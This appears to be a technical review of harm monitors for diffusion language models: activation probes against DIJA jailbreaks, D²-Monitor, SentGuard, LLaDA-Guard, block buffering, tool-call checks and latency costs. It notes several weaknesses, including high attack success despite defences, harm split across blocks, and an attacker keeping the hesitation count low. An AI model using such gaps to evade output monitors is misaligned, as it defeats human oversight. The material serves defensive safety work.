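In this study LLaDA wrote 128 tokens in blocks of 32, using 128 steps, so the detector ran a quarter of the way through the answer. The researchers report an AUROC of 0.988 on LLaDA and 0.992 on Dream-7B. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful example scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It doesn't measure how many false alarms the detector raises at the threshold in use. The thresholds ranged from 0.12 for LLaDA-8B-Instruct to 0.387 for Dream-7B, so the threshold probably needs tuning for each new model.

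With the full defence, DIJA attacks on LLaDA succeeded 63.4% of the time on one set of harmful requests, down from 85.5% with no defence. With only the detector removed, the rate was 84.0%, so nearly all the improvement depended on it. But 63.4% is still high for a system whose detector almost always ranks harmful text above harmless text. Either the detector missed many of the attacks, or it caught them and the rewritten block was harmful again. The reported figures don't separate the two. A service that withheld flagged answers instead of rewriting them would avoid the second failure.

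The study also compared detection at different points in the answer, this time on Dream-7B. DIJA succeeded 59.3% of the time when the check came 25% of the way through and 76% when it came at the end. The researchers conclude that detection has to be early, which is true for a defence that repairs the answer, because later text builds on the harmful part. An output filter that holds the text back is just as safe if it checks at the end, though it wastes the compute spent on the rest of the answer.

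Checking every block instead of only the first reduced DIJA's success on LLaDA from 59.3% to 52.6%. Refusals of harmless XSTest prompts hardly changed, at 15.3% and 15.0%. Checking every block used 39.4% more compute than undefended generation, compared with 19.5% more for a single check, and the researchers consider the gain too small to justify the difference. Multiplying by 4,000 weights takes almost no compute, so most of the increase presumably comes from rewriting flagged blocks. An operator who only wanted to stop harmful answers, not rewrite them, would avoid that extra compute and might well prefer to check every block.

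In the same paper, the researchers tracked the harm signal through the first block. They computed the average difference between activations for harmful and harmless prompts, then scored each token by how closely its activations matched that direction. The scores were low in the early steps, rose in the middle and peaked near the end. This seems to conflict with Hazimeh and colleagues, who found a strong signal before the first step. The difference in methods may explain this, because a trained classifier that averages over 256 positions can detect a pattern too faint to show in any one token.

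The signal also lasted. In successful attacks, 80% of the tokens that looked risky when the model chose them still looked risky 32 steps later, compared with 64% in failed attacks. Risky-looking tokens are common in both, so one is weak evidence on its own.

The detector waits until the first block is complete, so it starts no earlier than a text guard that reads the finished block. Its advantage is that it takes almost no time to run.

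### A verdict from every step

*D²-Monitor* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the whole sequence of denoising steps. A linear probe scores the averaged activations at every step. For some prompts, the score stays close to the boundary between "safe" and "unsafe" for several steps, and the probe is often wrong on these prompts. The researchers call this hesitation and use it to decide which cases need a stronger classifier.

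Let d_s be the probe's margin at step s, which is the signed distance from the boundary, and let τ be a small threshold. The hesitation count is the number of steps, out of S, at which the margin is smaller than τ in size:

n_τ = Σ 1[|d_s| < τ], summed over s = 1 to S

1[…] equals 1 when the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise. If n_τ is at most a limit λ, a majority vote over the linear probe's verdicts at the separate steps decides. If n_τ is larger, a second, bigger probe decides, using only the steps from the first hesitant one to the last.

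Here is an invented run of eight steps, with positive margins on the unsafe side and τ set to 0.5.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | −0.9 | −0.3 | +0.2 | +0.7 | +0.4 | +0.8 | +1.2 | +1.5 |
| Hesitant? | no | yes | yes | no | yes | no | no | no |

The count is 3. With λ = 2, the case goes to the bigger probe, which gets steps 2 to 5, including the confident step 4. With λ = 3, the majority vote decides instead, and the verdict is "unsafe" by six steps to two.

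Liu and colleagues trained the second, bigger probe only on examples with at least one hesitant step, so that it would specialise in difficult cases. They set τ so that about half of the examples had at least one such step. The number of hesitant steps is a good guide to difficulty. On LLaDA-8B-Instruct, the linear probe's F1 was about 90 on examples with none and between 55 and 77 on those with the most. Jailbreak-style prompts made up about 47% of the test set but 64% to 88% of the cases sent to the second probe.

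Combining all the steps into one verdict also avoids the extra false alarms that repeated checks would cause. The researchers tune the rule for the whole run, whether it has twelve steps or thirty-two.

The researchers tested the monitor on LLaDA models and compared it with Llama Guard 3 1B, a 1.12-billion-parameter text classifier from Meta that they trained further on the same data. The scores are macro F1, and the monitor's scores are given as ranges across its two versions and the eight-billion-parameter models.

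| Test set | Trained on | D²-Monitor | Tuned Llama Guard 3 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix | WildGuardMix | 88.2–89.5 | 89.9 |
| ToxicChat | ToxicChat | 87.9–90.4 | 90.4 |
| ToxicChat | WildGuardMix | 71.6–75.3 | 80.4 |
| OpenAI-Moderation | WildGuardMix | 66.8–70.5 | 74.5 |

On data like its training data, the monitor performs nearly as well as a guard with more than a thousand times as many parameters. On new datasets it falls behind the guard, by five to nine points on ToxicChat and four to eight on OpenAI-Moderation. The true gap may be slightly larger, because the researchers chose τ and λ for the new datasets using held-out examples from those datasets. That choice moved F1 by at most about 3.5 points on ToxicChat, so it can't have changed the gap much. The other probes they tried also lost accuracy on new data, so the weakness seems common to probes in general.

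The hesitation rule improves only modestly on a simple probe. On LLaDA-8B-Instruct and WildGuardMix, a linear probe on the average of all steps scored 87.6, and the best version of the monitor scored 89.5. Using all steps instead of only the last one didn't always help. On LLaDA 1.5, a linear probe on the final step alone scored 87.9, slightly more than the same kind of probe on all steps. The rule does reduce computation, because most prompts never reach the bigger probe.

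### How far the monitor's result goes

In these tests, the labels in WildGuardMix and the other two datasets indicate whether the prompt is harmful. The correct output for the monitor is therefore "unsafe" when the model refuses a dangerous request, and "safe" when a harmless-looking prompt leads to a dangerous response. An F1 near 90 means that the activations can be used to identify what kind of request the model received, but it is little evidence about what the model wrote.

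In these tests, Llama Guard classified the text of the prompt, so it could have finished before the model started to write. The monitor reached about the same score only after the model had run all its denoising steps, though it saves compute. On this evidence, the monitor adds little accuracy for an operator who already runs an input check, although the two might make different mistakes, as Hazimeh and colleagues' two classifiers did.

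The error rates are high for a filter that acts alone. On the eight-billion-parameter models, the monitor wrongly flagged 6.2% to 6.8% of harmless prompts in WildGuardMix and missed 15% to 18% of harmful ones. Tuned Llama Guard had similar error rates, wrongly flagging 5.8% and missing 15%. Much of this dataset consists of prompts written to fool classifiers, so ordinary traffic should cause fewer false alarms.

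The monitor also gives its verdict later than the phrase "monitoring during denoising" suggests. It can't apply its rule until it knows how many steps were hesitant, and the bigger probe needs the last hesitant step. In the main setting, LLaDA wrote 128 tokens in 32 steps. For LLaDA-8B-Instruct on ToxicChat, tuning gave λ = 24 for one version of the monitor and λ = 4 for the other. If a prompt never causes hesitation, the monitor with λ = 4 can rule out the bigger probe only after step 28. With λ = 24, it can do so after step 8, but the majority vote still needs 17 steps that agree. So the easiest cases could end about halfway through, while the difficult ones would have to wait for the end. These early stopping points are calculated from the rule and have not been tested, since Liu and colleagues report accuracy only for complete runs.

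After the model finished, the version with a small neural network as its second probe took less than 1 millisecond to return a verdict in the reported timings, and the version that weighs the steps by attention took 5 to 8 milliseconds. Both times are shorter than one of DiffusionGemma's denoising steps. A verdict that arrives with the last step can therefore still be useful, because the service can act on it before a text guard returns a result.

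The monitor could be less reliable on models whose step count varies. It still outperformed the other probes when the researchers changed the number of steps without retraining, but each test used the same number for every prompt. DiffusionGemma's step count varies from block to block, and a block that finishes in fewer than 24 steps could never reach a fixed limit of 24 hesitant steps. An operator would probably have to use the share of hesitant steps instead of the count.

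The largest model in the study, LLaDA 2.0 mini, has 16 billion parameters, fewer than DiffusionGemma and far fewer than LLaDA 2.1 Flash. On this model, the monitor's F1 on WildGuardMix fell to about 83.5. The other probes' scores fell too, and the monitor's lead over them was larger than on the smaller models. The researchers suggest that the lower scores come from this model's shorter activation vectors. They also say that nobody has solved how to keep such a monitor calibrated when the model or the content policy changes. Hazimeh and colleagues have one encouraging result on model changes. Classifiers they trained on LLaDA-8B-Instruct worked on LLaDA 1.5, a further-trained version of it, and vice versa, with average attack success below 4.5% in both cases.

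Liu and colleagues also warn that an attacker who could keep the hesitation count low might avoid the second probe.

### Labels that describe the answer

Research on factual errors shows that a detector for diffusion models can learn from labels on the answer. *DeMTS* (2026) records the model's uncertainty about each token at each denoising step, combines this with information about the text's meaning, and learns to predict whether the finished response contains false or unsupported statements. *DynHD* (2026) has the same goal and tracks how the evidence changes from step to step. It reports that the trend over the whole process is important for detecting these errors, and it criticises an earlier detector, TraceDet, for using only a few selected steps.

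A harm detector could use the same kind of label. The developers would let the model answer a large set of prompts, judge each finished answer with a good text guard, and train the probe to predict that judgment from the activations. The set would have to include harmful prompts that the model refused and harmless-looking prompts that led to harmful answers, because the prompt label and the answer label disagree in these cases. If the probe did no better on these cases than a classifier that reads only the prompt, the extra activations would add nothing about the answer.

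## How should a filter treat a block that arrives all at once?

Judging a block only once it is final avoids the main problems with judging drafts or activations. The text can no longer change, it contains no leftover noise, and the operator needs no access to the model's internals. But the guard has to classify up to 256 tokens at once, and the user sees none of them until it finishes.

### Hold, judge, release

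Block screening repeats the same steps for every block.

1. The model denoises the block until all its tokens are final.
2. The service holds the block in a buffer, out of the user's sight.
3. The guard reads the prompt, the earlier blocks of the answer and the new block, and gives one verdict on the answer so far.
4. If the verdict is "safe", the service sends the block to the user. Otherwise it withholds the block and ends the answer, usually with a refusal or an error message.

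The guard needs to see the prompt because many answers are hard to judge without it. "About 200 grams would be enough" is harmless in an answer about flour and dangerous in one about explosives. The "food flavorings" trick against Anthropic's older classifier relied on answers that looked harmless without the prompt.

The prompt can also mislead a guard. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) paired each of 250 safe answers with a safe prompt and then with an unsafe one, and had several guards judge the answers. With the unsafe prompt, Qwen's full-text guard flagged 42 percentage points more of the answers, and WildGuard, another open guard model, flagged 31 points more. For NemoGuard, which uses a separate template for judging answers, the difference was 0.4 points. A guard that relies on the prompt as heavily as the first two may withhold a good refusal.

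The service could discard the flagged block and have the model denoise a new one from fresh noise instead of ending the answer. But each retry gives the guard another chance to miss a harmful block. Suppose the guard misses one harmful block in ten, independently each time, and the model writes a harmful block at every attempt. The chance that a harmful block gets through within three attempts is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%.

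### Starting the next block before the verdict

The operator can run the guard before the next block starts or while the model is denoising it. Both options are equally safe for the user, because the finished block stays in the buffer until the guard has checked it. The choice affects only speed and how much computation is wasted.

If the model waits for the filter to check each block before starting the next, a flag wastes only the work spent on that block. If it doesn't wait, a flag also wastes the denoising steps already run on the next block, and any draft of the block after that if the decoder drafts ahead. To continue the answer with a rewritten block, the service must also clear the flagged block from the key-value cache, because the model would otherwise condition later text on the harmful block.

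This waste is small in ordinary traffic. If the guard flags 0.5% of blocks and finishes checking each one before the next is written, the service discards at most one extra block for every 200 it writes. Checking each block while writing the next is therefore the better default for long answers. It doesn't help when an answer fits into one block, as many of DiffusionGemma's do with reasoning switched off.

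### Buffered and asynchronous filters in the cloud

Commercial services already hold text back for models that write one token at a time. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering*, Azure OpenAI, the company's cloud service for OpenAI's models, by default buffers the output, runs its filters on it and returns the text only if it passes. Customers therefore receive the answer in chunks, much as they would from a diffusion model.

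Customers can instead choose asynchronous filtering, where the service sends each token immediately and runs the filters in the background. If a filter finds a violation, the stream stops, but Microsoft guarantees the signal only within about 1,000 characters of the offending text. In one of Microsoft's sample streams, a user asks for the lyrics of "Hey Jude", and the record that accompanies the stop covers characters 65 to 1,056, which the service had already sent.

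Microsoft's *Content streaming* recommends the default filtering mode for customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries, and the asynchronous mode for uses such as internal development tools and writing assistants, where the customer's program can remove text it has already displayed. In both modes the customer pays for the tokens generated before the filter stops the output.

Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service for running models, offers the same choice. According to Amazon's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*, the default synchronous mode buffers and scans each chunk before sending it. The asynchronous mode sends chunks immediately and blocks later ones after it finds a violation. It can't mask sensitive information such as phone numbers, presumably because the user receives the text before the scan finishes.

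NVIDIA's *Working with Streaming Output* gives a configuration for the company's guardrail software that checks 200 tokens at a time, close to the size of a DiffusionGemma block. But it turns on an option called "stream_first", which sends each chunk before checking it. In NVIDIA's test of 20 requests, the first text appeared after 0.55 seconds on average with streaming and 3.68 seconds without it. That gain came from showing unchecked text, so it doesn't predict how soon text would appear if each chunk were checked first.

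The buffered mode works almost the same way for diffusion models, since a finished block can go straight into the buffer. The main difference is that the operator can't make the chunks smaller than a block. AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* (2026) lists a default interval of 50 characters between checks for Bedrock's agents. A block of 256 tokens has about 1,000 characters of English, or twenty times as many.

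The asynchronous mode would also run on finished blocks, but it would protect users much less. Microsoft's 1,000-character window is about the length of one DiffusionGemma block. With an autoregressive model, the filter may stop the output after the user has seen only a sentence or two of harmful text. A block decoder would show the whole harmful block before the filter started, and if the answer had only one block, the user would already have the full answer. Neither mode suits drafts. Microsoft's asynchronous filter, for example, records how many characters it has checked, and this number never goes down, so it can't account for text that changes later.

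### SentGuard holds back each sentence

*SentGuard* applies the same hold-and-release principle to autoregressive text, in much smaller pieces. The generating model writes each new sentence into a hidden buffer while the guard checks everything up to the end of the previous one, so the user's screen stays about one sentence behind. The software also splits text at commas, so a piece may be only part of a sentence. In the developers' timing tests, pieces were about ten tokens long. The developers tested *SentGuard* on five datasets.

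The StreamSafe dataset was built to teach the guard to judge unfinished answers and to change its verdict where harm appears. It has about 8,900 complete conversations and 52,600 that stop partway. Some come from an existing safety dataset, Aegis 2.0. For the others, language models answered simulated harmful requests, sometimes safely and sometimes not. Annotations mark the first unsafe sentence in each harmful answer. Up to two prefixes that end before that sentence are labeled "safe". Prefixes that end within the next few sentences are labeled "unsafe", as is the complete answer.

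SentGuard is a Qwen3 model with four billion parameters. It trained first on complete conversations and then on a mixture, with the loss

loss = (loss on complete answers) + 4 × (loss on prefixes)

The table shows results on StreamSafe's test set of 683 safe and 517 unsafe answers. Each guard reread the answer after every piece, and a safe answer counts as a false alarm if the guard flagged it at any reading. SentGuard's false-alarm rate here is derived from its average over the five datasets.

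| Guard | Unsafe answers caught within one piece | Within two | Within six | Safe answers flagged at some reading | F1 on complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SentGuard | 54.6% | 89.8% | 99.8% | 4.8% | 98.7 |
| GPT-5.5, with a prompt | 19.1% | 31.1% | 88.8% | 7.4% | 95.8 |
| Qwen3Guard, full-text, 8B | 35.2% | 52.0% | 95.4% | 45.4% | 95.3 |
| WildGuard, 7B | 48.5% | 61.5% | 93.1% | 45.2% | 95.4 |

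StreamSafe favours SentGuard, which was trained on data made the same way. Across all five datasets, SentGuard caught 90.5% of the unsafe answers within two pieces and wrongly flagged 7.4% of the safe ones, though on Safe-RLHF, one of the five, it wrongly flagged 15.2%. Its average F1 on complete answers was 88.7, about the same as the 88.5 for Qwen's full-text guard, so its advantage is on unfinished text.

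Training on prefixes seems to matter a good deal. On WildGuardTest, the full version caught 83.5% of the unsafe answers after one piece, while a version trained only on complete answers caught 53.9%. The developers conclude that the gain is more than the effect of a lower threshold because it persists at later pieces. But a lower threshold would also raise detection at later pieces, and they don't report false alarms for this comparison.

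### What a finished block changes for the guard

A 256-token block contains about 25 of SentGuard's pieces. By the sixth piece, the guards in the table had caught 89% to nearly 100% of the unsafe answers, so a guard that judges a whole block has far more text than it usually needs. Nothing leaves the buffer until the block is complete, so the guard can check the whole block once, at the end.

Checking an answer once, when it is complete, should greatly reduce false alarms. Qwen's full-text guard wrongly flagged 45.4% of the safe StreamSafe answers when it reread each one after every piece. On complete answers, its F1 was 95.3. The set has 517 unsafe answers, so that score means at most 51 false alarms and misses combined, and the guard wrongly flagged at most about 7.5% of the safe answers. An answer that fits into one block is a short, complete text, so an operator could screen it with an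 ordinary full-response guard, with no new training.

Such an answer also doesn't need token-level labels like those for Qwen's streaming guard. One label for the whole text is enough, and many existing datasets provide one.

Longer answers are harder to moderate because every block but the last ends partway through the answer. Li and colleagues found that guards trained on complete answers raise many false alarms on prefixes. Checking once per block would at least give such a guard far fewer prefixes to classify. A developer could adapt StreamSafe's method by cutting training answers at block ends and labelling each prefix by whether the harm has appeared yet. The developer would need to mark only the first unsafe sentence in each harmful answer.

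Screening whole blocks also loses most of what stopping early would save. SentGuard's stops saved between 64 and 451 tokens per unsafe answer, depending on the dataset. Judging by its developers' figures, these answers averaged roughly 90 to 470 tokens. In three of the five datasets, the average unsafe answer would fit into one DiffusionGemma block, so stopping it after screening the block would save no denoising.

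### A diffusion model as the guard

A finished block also suits guards that read in both directions. An ordinary guard reads from left to right, but it can still take the whole block into account if it classifies the block at the end. In a bidirectional guard, even the activations for an early word depend on the words that come later.

Lek and colleagues built such a guard, LLaDA-Guard, by further training the masked diffusion model LLaDA-8B-Instruct on 40,000 labelled examples. Most guards read a text and predict the word "safe" or "unsafe". LLaDA-Guard is given each label in turn, with part of the text hidden, and the system measures how well the model can restore the hidden words. The score is

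s(M) = log p(x_M | context, "unsafe") − log p(x_M | context, "safe")

M is the stretch of text being judged, x_M is its tokens, and the context is everything else, such as the prompt. A positive score s means that the text is more probable under the unsafe label than under the safe one. If both labels are equally likely beforehand, the sigmoid of s is the estimated probability that the text is unsafe.

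A masked model can't compute these probabilities exactly, so the researchers estimate them. They hide a random 15% of the tokens in M, sum the log probabilities the model gives the true tokens, and multiply the sum by |M| ÷ |S|, where |S| is the number of hidden tokens. They repeat this with three random selections and average the results.

Suppose that an invented 20-token answer explains how to get into a neighbour's house, and that the first selection hides three words.

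| Hidden word | Probability given "unsafe" | Probability given "safe" | ln(unsafe ÷ safe) |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| latch | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.049 |
| quietly | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.223 |

The last column adds up to 0.272, and multiplying by 20 ÷ 3 gives a score of 1.81, or a probability of 0.86. If the other two selections gave scores of −0.60 and 0.90, the average score would be 0.70 and the probability 0.67. One selection can give a misleading score when so few words are hidden, so the method averages several.

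LLaDA-Guard had an average F1 of 84.9 over six test sets, level with WildGuard (84.8) and above Qwen's eight-billion-parameter full-text guard (82.8). Its lead comes from the three sets that contain only prompts. On the three sets of answers, which matter for an output filter, it averaged 89.3, slightly below Qwen (89.5) and WildGuard (90.4).

LLaDA-Guard correctly judged 87.9% of harmless requests that sound alarming, such as how to kill a mosquito, compared with 80.2% for Qwen's guard and 77.0% for WildGuard. The average gap between its stated confidence and its actual accuracy was 8.75 points, the smallest of the 13 guards tested, compared with 13.8 for Qwen's. A smaller gap helps an operator choose a threshold.

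Lek and colleagues tested whether the reconstruction score was responsible by having the same model predict the label directly. Average F1 on five sets fell from 83.3 to 79.2, with the largest drops on answers. But they had trained the model for reconstruction and did not retrain it for direct prediction, so the comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of the reconstruction score.

The tests on partial text used only prompts. One test revealed the XSTest prompts from left to right in steps of 10% and recomputed each guard's score at every step. The left-to-right guards' scores often jumped to near certainty at a phrase such as "credit card details", while LLaDA-Guard's score rose more smoothly. Another test moved the decisive phrase to different positions inside prompts padded with harmless filler. Several left-to-right guards did much worse when the phrase came early in a long prompt,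 but LLaDA-Guard stayed close to its best result.

These results are encouraging for block screening, although they don't show how well the guard would judge the first block of a long answer. The formula allows M to be the newest block, with the prompt and earlier blocks as context. But the model was trained on complete prompts and answers, so it would probably need further training for this use. It also needs six passes per verdict, three selections for each of two labels, while an ordinary guard needs one. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that this can take a lot of compute for a busy service.

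### Harm that takes more than one block

A harmful answer may list materials in its first block and explain what to do with them in its third. A guard that checks each block alone could approve every block. The configuration in NVIDIA's documentation includes 50 tokens from the previous chunk, which is too little to connect the first block with the third. *SentGuard* checks the entire prefix each time, and a guard for blocks should do the same.

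Rereading the whole answer each time a block arrives takes relatively little compute when blocks are large. For a 600-token answer in 256-token blocks, a guard that does this reads 256 + 512 + 600 = 1,368 tokens, compared with about 6,100 if it rereads the answer every 32 tokens. A left-to-right guard with a cache reads only 600. A bidirectional guard can't reuse a cache like this because each new block changes its activations for the earlier ones.

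The service can't take back text it has released, even if the filter reads everything. By the time the third block makes the harm clear, the user already has the list of materials. StreamSafe labels the text before the first unsafe sentence as safe, so a guard trained on it would learn to release that list.

SentGuard has a third label, "uncertain", for text that shows signs of risk but gives too little evidence to decide. In its main tests, "uncertain" counted as unsafe. A block screener could instead hold an uncertain block in the buffer until the next block is final, then judge the two together. Only users with borderline answers would wait longer. The value of this suggestion would depend on how often harmless answers receive the label.

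### Cut sentences and nearly empty blocks

Blocks end after a fixed number of tokens, so most full blocks end in the middle of a sentence. One might end with "Some people think it is fine to take the whole packet at once", and the next might begin with ", but that can destroy the liver". A guard that reads only the first block could flag a warning as dangerous advice. It could also miss a harmful sentence if the block ends just before the words that make it harmful.

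NVIDIA carries over 50 tokens partly for this reason, so that the next check covers the complete sentence, but by then the service has already released or withheld the first half. A safer rule is to release the block only up to its last complete sentence and hold the rest until the next block is final. The guard then always judges text that ends with a complete sentence, as SentGuard does, and the user waits longer only for the last few words.

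The rule depends on finding the ends of sentences reliably. SentGuard's splitter treats every full stop as the end of a sentence, including those in decimal numbers, abbreviations and web addresses. For program code, the end of a line is probably a better place to split.

Some blocks contain very little text. The third block of a 600-token answer has 88 tokens, followed by padding that the service should strip before passing the block to the guard. A last block might contain only "Yes, that would work." A guard can't tell whether these words are safe from the block alone, but it can interpret them if it also has the prompt and the earlier blocks.

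LLaDA's 32-token blocks and Nemotron's 16-token blocks are often shorter than a sentence, so a filter that checks each block as it arrives often has to judge an unfinished sentence. On StreamSafe, Qwen's full-text guard had caught only 52% of the unsafe answers after about 20 tokens, but 95% after about 60. An operator could give the guard more text by checking several short blocks together. Eight 32-token blocks contain as much text as one DiffusionGemma block, but the user has to wait for all eight before seeing any of them.

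### Tool calls

Many models can also call tools by writing structured commands that other software carries out, such as to send an email or delete a file. A web page can remove a harmful sentence after displaying it, but a sent email can't be recalled. A block decoder can produce a complete command in one step, and software that runs it as soon as the block is final would act before the guard has checked it. Tool calls therefore have to wait in the same buffer as the text, and an asynchronous filter can't protect them.

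A text filter doesn't necessarily cover tool calls. Microsoft's Foundry, a platform for building AI applications, has separate checkpoints for the user's input, the tool call, the tool's response and the final output. The checkpoints for tool calls and tool responses are in preview and work only for agents, which are models set up to carry out tasks with tools. An agent's settings replace those of its underlying model. In Microsoft's example, an agent has a violence filter on its input and output but not on its tools, so its tool calls aren't scanned for violence. Microsoft says each checkpoint adds roughly 50 to 100 milliseconds, which gives customers a reason to leave some off.

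A block can also end partway through a command. If it ends after "/reports", an instruction to delete the folder "/reports/2019" looks like one to delete "/reports". The service should hold the command until it is complete before passing it to the guard. Running the guard while the model writes the next block saves no time here, since the model usually has to wait for the tool's result before it writes more.

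A content guard may approve a damaging command even after reading the whole command, because deleting the wrong folder fits none of StreamSafe's eight categories of harm, which include violence, sexual content and self-harm. *SentGuard* recommends separate permission checks on tool use. Such a check, for example a rule that an agent may delete files only in its own working folder, applies whether the command is written one token at a time or arrives in a block.

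## How much of the speed advantage survives screening?

With block screening, the user waits for the guard as well as the model. The faster the model, the larger the guard's share of the wait, and the guard's running time offsets part of the time that parallel decoding saves. Researchers have mostly timed parallel models and guards separately, so combined figures are usually calculated from those separate timings rather than measured on a working service.

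### Speed without a guard

The DiffusionGemma Team timed one request at a time on a single H100, with 4,096 tokens of input and 1,024 of output. A denoising step took 13.56 milliseconds on average, and the model produced 19.74 tokens per step across seven benchmarks, which works out to 1,456 tokens per second. On the same chip, Gemma 4 wrote 204 tokens per second, or 303 with speculative decoding, so DiffusionGemma was 7.1 and 4.8 times as fast, respectively.

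Each DiffusionGemma pass keeps the chip busy 3.2 times as long as a Gemma 4 pass, mostly because of three operations. Running Gemma 4's experts, small sub-networks that each handle only some of the tokens, takes 4.3 times as long because the chip has to fetch more weights. One token uses eight experts per layer, while a block of 256 tokens uses about 84. Attention, which relates tokens to one another, takes four times as long. Choosing the tokens takes 3.06 milliseconds instead of 0.56.

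The speed-up is the number of tokens per pass, 19.74, divided by the slowdown of each pass. The slowdown is 2.77 when it includes work outside the chip, which takes about a millisecond per pass for both models, so the speed-up is 7.1.

At these speeds, DiffusionGemma finishes a 256-token block in 0.176 seconds. Gemma 4 takes 1.25 seconds for the same number of tokens, or 0.84 seconds with speculative decoding.

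Speed varies widely between tasks. With reasoning switched off, DiffusionGemma wrote 1,966 tokens per second on school mathematics but only 732 on a test of following instructions. Sahoo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Lossless Speedups in LLMs via Discrete Diffusion*, measured 28.9 tokens per pass on school mathematics and 5.6 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software projects. At 13.56 milliseconds a pass, 5.6 tokens per pass would be about 410 tokens per second, only twice Gemma 4's speed. The model may produce fewer tokens per pass on SWE-bench Verified because it writes many short commands, each of which leaves most of a block empty.

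DiffusionGemma also writes shorter answers. With reasoning on, its answers averaged 4,001 tokens over the seven benchmarks, compared with 7,207 for Gemma 4, so it finishes a typical answer about 13 times as fast. But it makes more mistakes, scoring 69.1% on problems from the 2026 AIME, a mathematics competition, compared with 88.3% for Gemma 4. The calculations below compare texts of equal length, so they don't account for the differences in answer length or accuracy.

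### One guard call per block

Let D be the time the parallel model takes to finish a block, A the time the autoregressive model takes to write the same number of tokens, and G the guard latency. If the service holds back both texts until a guard has judged them, the user gets the autoregressive text after A + G and the parallel text after D + G. The speed-up is

(A + G) ÷ (D + G)

However, a service can check autoregressive text with a streaming classifier while the model writes it, which adds very little to the total time. The speed-up is then

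A ÷ (D + G)

The table uses the measured values of A and D with three assumed guard latencies. The middle latency equals the time DiffusionGemma takes to write a block.

| Guard latency | Both texts held | Gemma 4 checked as it streams | Gemma 4 with speculative decoding, checked as it streams |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 7.1× | 7.1× | 4.8× |
| 50 ms | 5.8× | 5.6× | 3.7× |
| 176 ms | 4.1× | 3.6× | 2.4× |
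| 500 ms | 2.6× | 1.9× | 1.3× |

The last two columns are the fairer comparison, because operators of autoregressive models can already use streaming classifiers. In those columns, a guard that takes as long as the block halves the speed-up. DiffusionGemma is no longer faster once the guard's time, G, reaches A − D, which is about 1.08 seconds against plain Gemma 4 and 0.67 seconds against Gemma 4 with speculative decoding.

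The guard also limits the speed-up from faster decoders. Even if decoding a block took no time, the speed-up could not exceed A ÷ G, or 2.5 with a 500-millisecond guard. The 16.3% gain that Shen and colleagues got from starting the next block early would raise the speed-up over streamed Gemma 4 from 5.6 to 6.2 with a 50-millisecond guard, but only from 1.86 to 1.93 with a 500-millisecond guard.

### Running the guard during the next block

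If the service waits for a verdict after every block, an answer of K blocks takes K × (D + G). If the model starts the next block while the guard reads the last one, the total time is

D + G + (K − 1) × max(D, G)

The first block takes D to generate and G to screen. After that, a verdict arrives every D or G, whichever is longer. When G is less than D, the total for K blocks is K × D + G, so screening adds only G to the time for the whole answer. When G is greater than D, the total is D + K × G.

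For an answer of four full blocks, or 1,024 tokens, Gemma 4 takes 5.02 seconds. DiffusionGemma alone takes 0.70 seconds.

| Guard latency | Waiting after each block | Speed-up | Overlapping | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 ms | 0.90 s | 5.6× | 0.75 s | 6.7× |
| 176 ms | 1.41 s | 3.6× | 0.88 s | 5.7× |
| 500 ms | 2.70 s | 1.9× | 2.18 s | 2.3× |

*SentGuard* gives a partial check on the formula. It simulated a model writing 160-token answers in 16 pieces, with a guard that took 36 milliseconds per call. When the model waited for each verdict, the guard added 576 milliseconds to the answer. When the model kept writing while the guard judged, this fell to 36 milliseconds at every writing speed from 20 to 160 tokens per second, as the formula predicts. At 320 tokens per second, the model wrote each piece faster than the guard could judge it, and the overhead rose to 102.5 milliseconds,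 compared with 107 from the formula.

A slow guard adds less delay if it checks several blocks in one call. In the 500-millisecond case, the guard finishes checking the first block after 676 milliseconds, when the model has almost completed the other three. If the guard waits another 27 milliseconds and checks all three together, the answer is complete after about 1.2 seconds instead of 2.18. This assumes that the guard takes little more time to read three blocks than one, which is more plausible if it spends most of its time generating its verdict.

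A guard should not check DiffusionGemma's text in sentence-sized pieces, because a guard that needs 36 milliseconds for every ten tokens can approve at most 278 tokens per second, not much more than Gemma 4 writes. Screening drafts is also slow. If the decoder waited 36 milliseconds for the guard to check each of 12 drafts, a block would take 0.61 seconds and the speed-up would fall from 7.1 times to about 2.

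### The first words on the screen

Total time matters most to software that needs the complete answer before it can continue. A human reader also notices how long the first words take to appear, and the autoregressive model shows them sooner. The next table assumes a 36-millisecond guard and leaves out the time to process the prompt.

| Service | First text appears | All 256 tokens visible |
|---|---|---|
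| Gemma 4, unchecked stream | 5 ms | 1,255 ms |
| Gemma 4, ten-token pieces held for the guard | 85 ms | 1,291 ms |
| Gemma 4, whole answer held | 1,291 ms | 1,291 ms |
| DiffusionGemma, blocks unchecked | 176 ms | 176 ms |
| DiffusionGemma, block screening | 212 ms | 212 ms |

Most of the 212 milliseconds comes from the model, and no guard can shorten that part. An unchecked Gemma 4 stream would have shown about 43 tokens in those 212 milliseconds, while the DiffusionGemma user sees nothing until the whole block appears.

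Few readers would mind a delay that long. Even plain Gemma 4 writes far faster than people read, so a parallel model's speed helps readers little when the visible answer is short. It helps more when the model reasons at length before answering. DiffusionGemma averaged 4.72 seconds on the AIME problems, where its responses ran to 6,445 tokens. Gemma 4 would need about 32 seconds to write that much.

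### Short answers lose the most

A guard with a given latency takes up a larger share of the total time when the answer is short. The next table compares DiffusionGemma's measured times on three benchmarks with the time Gemma 4 would need to stream the same number of tokens. The table assumes one guard call at the end, which suits answers of one or two blocks, and longer answers if the service hides the reasoning and screens only the final answer.

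| Task | Tokens | DiffusionGemma's time | No guard | 50 ms | 176 ms | 500 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics, no reasoning | 298 | 0.15 s | 9.6× | 7.2× | 4.5× | 2.2× |
| Following instructions, no reasoning | 239 | 0.33 s | 3.6× | 3.1× | 2.3× | 1.4× |
| AIME problems, with reasoning | 6,445 | 4.72 s | 6.7× | 6.6× | 6.5× | 6.1× |

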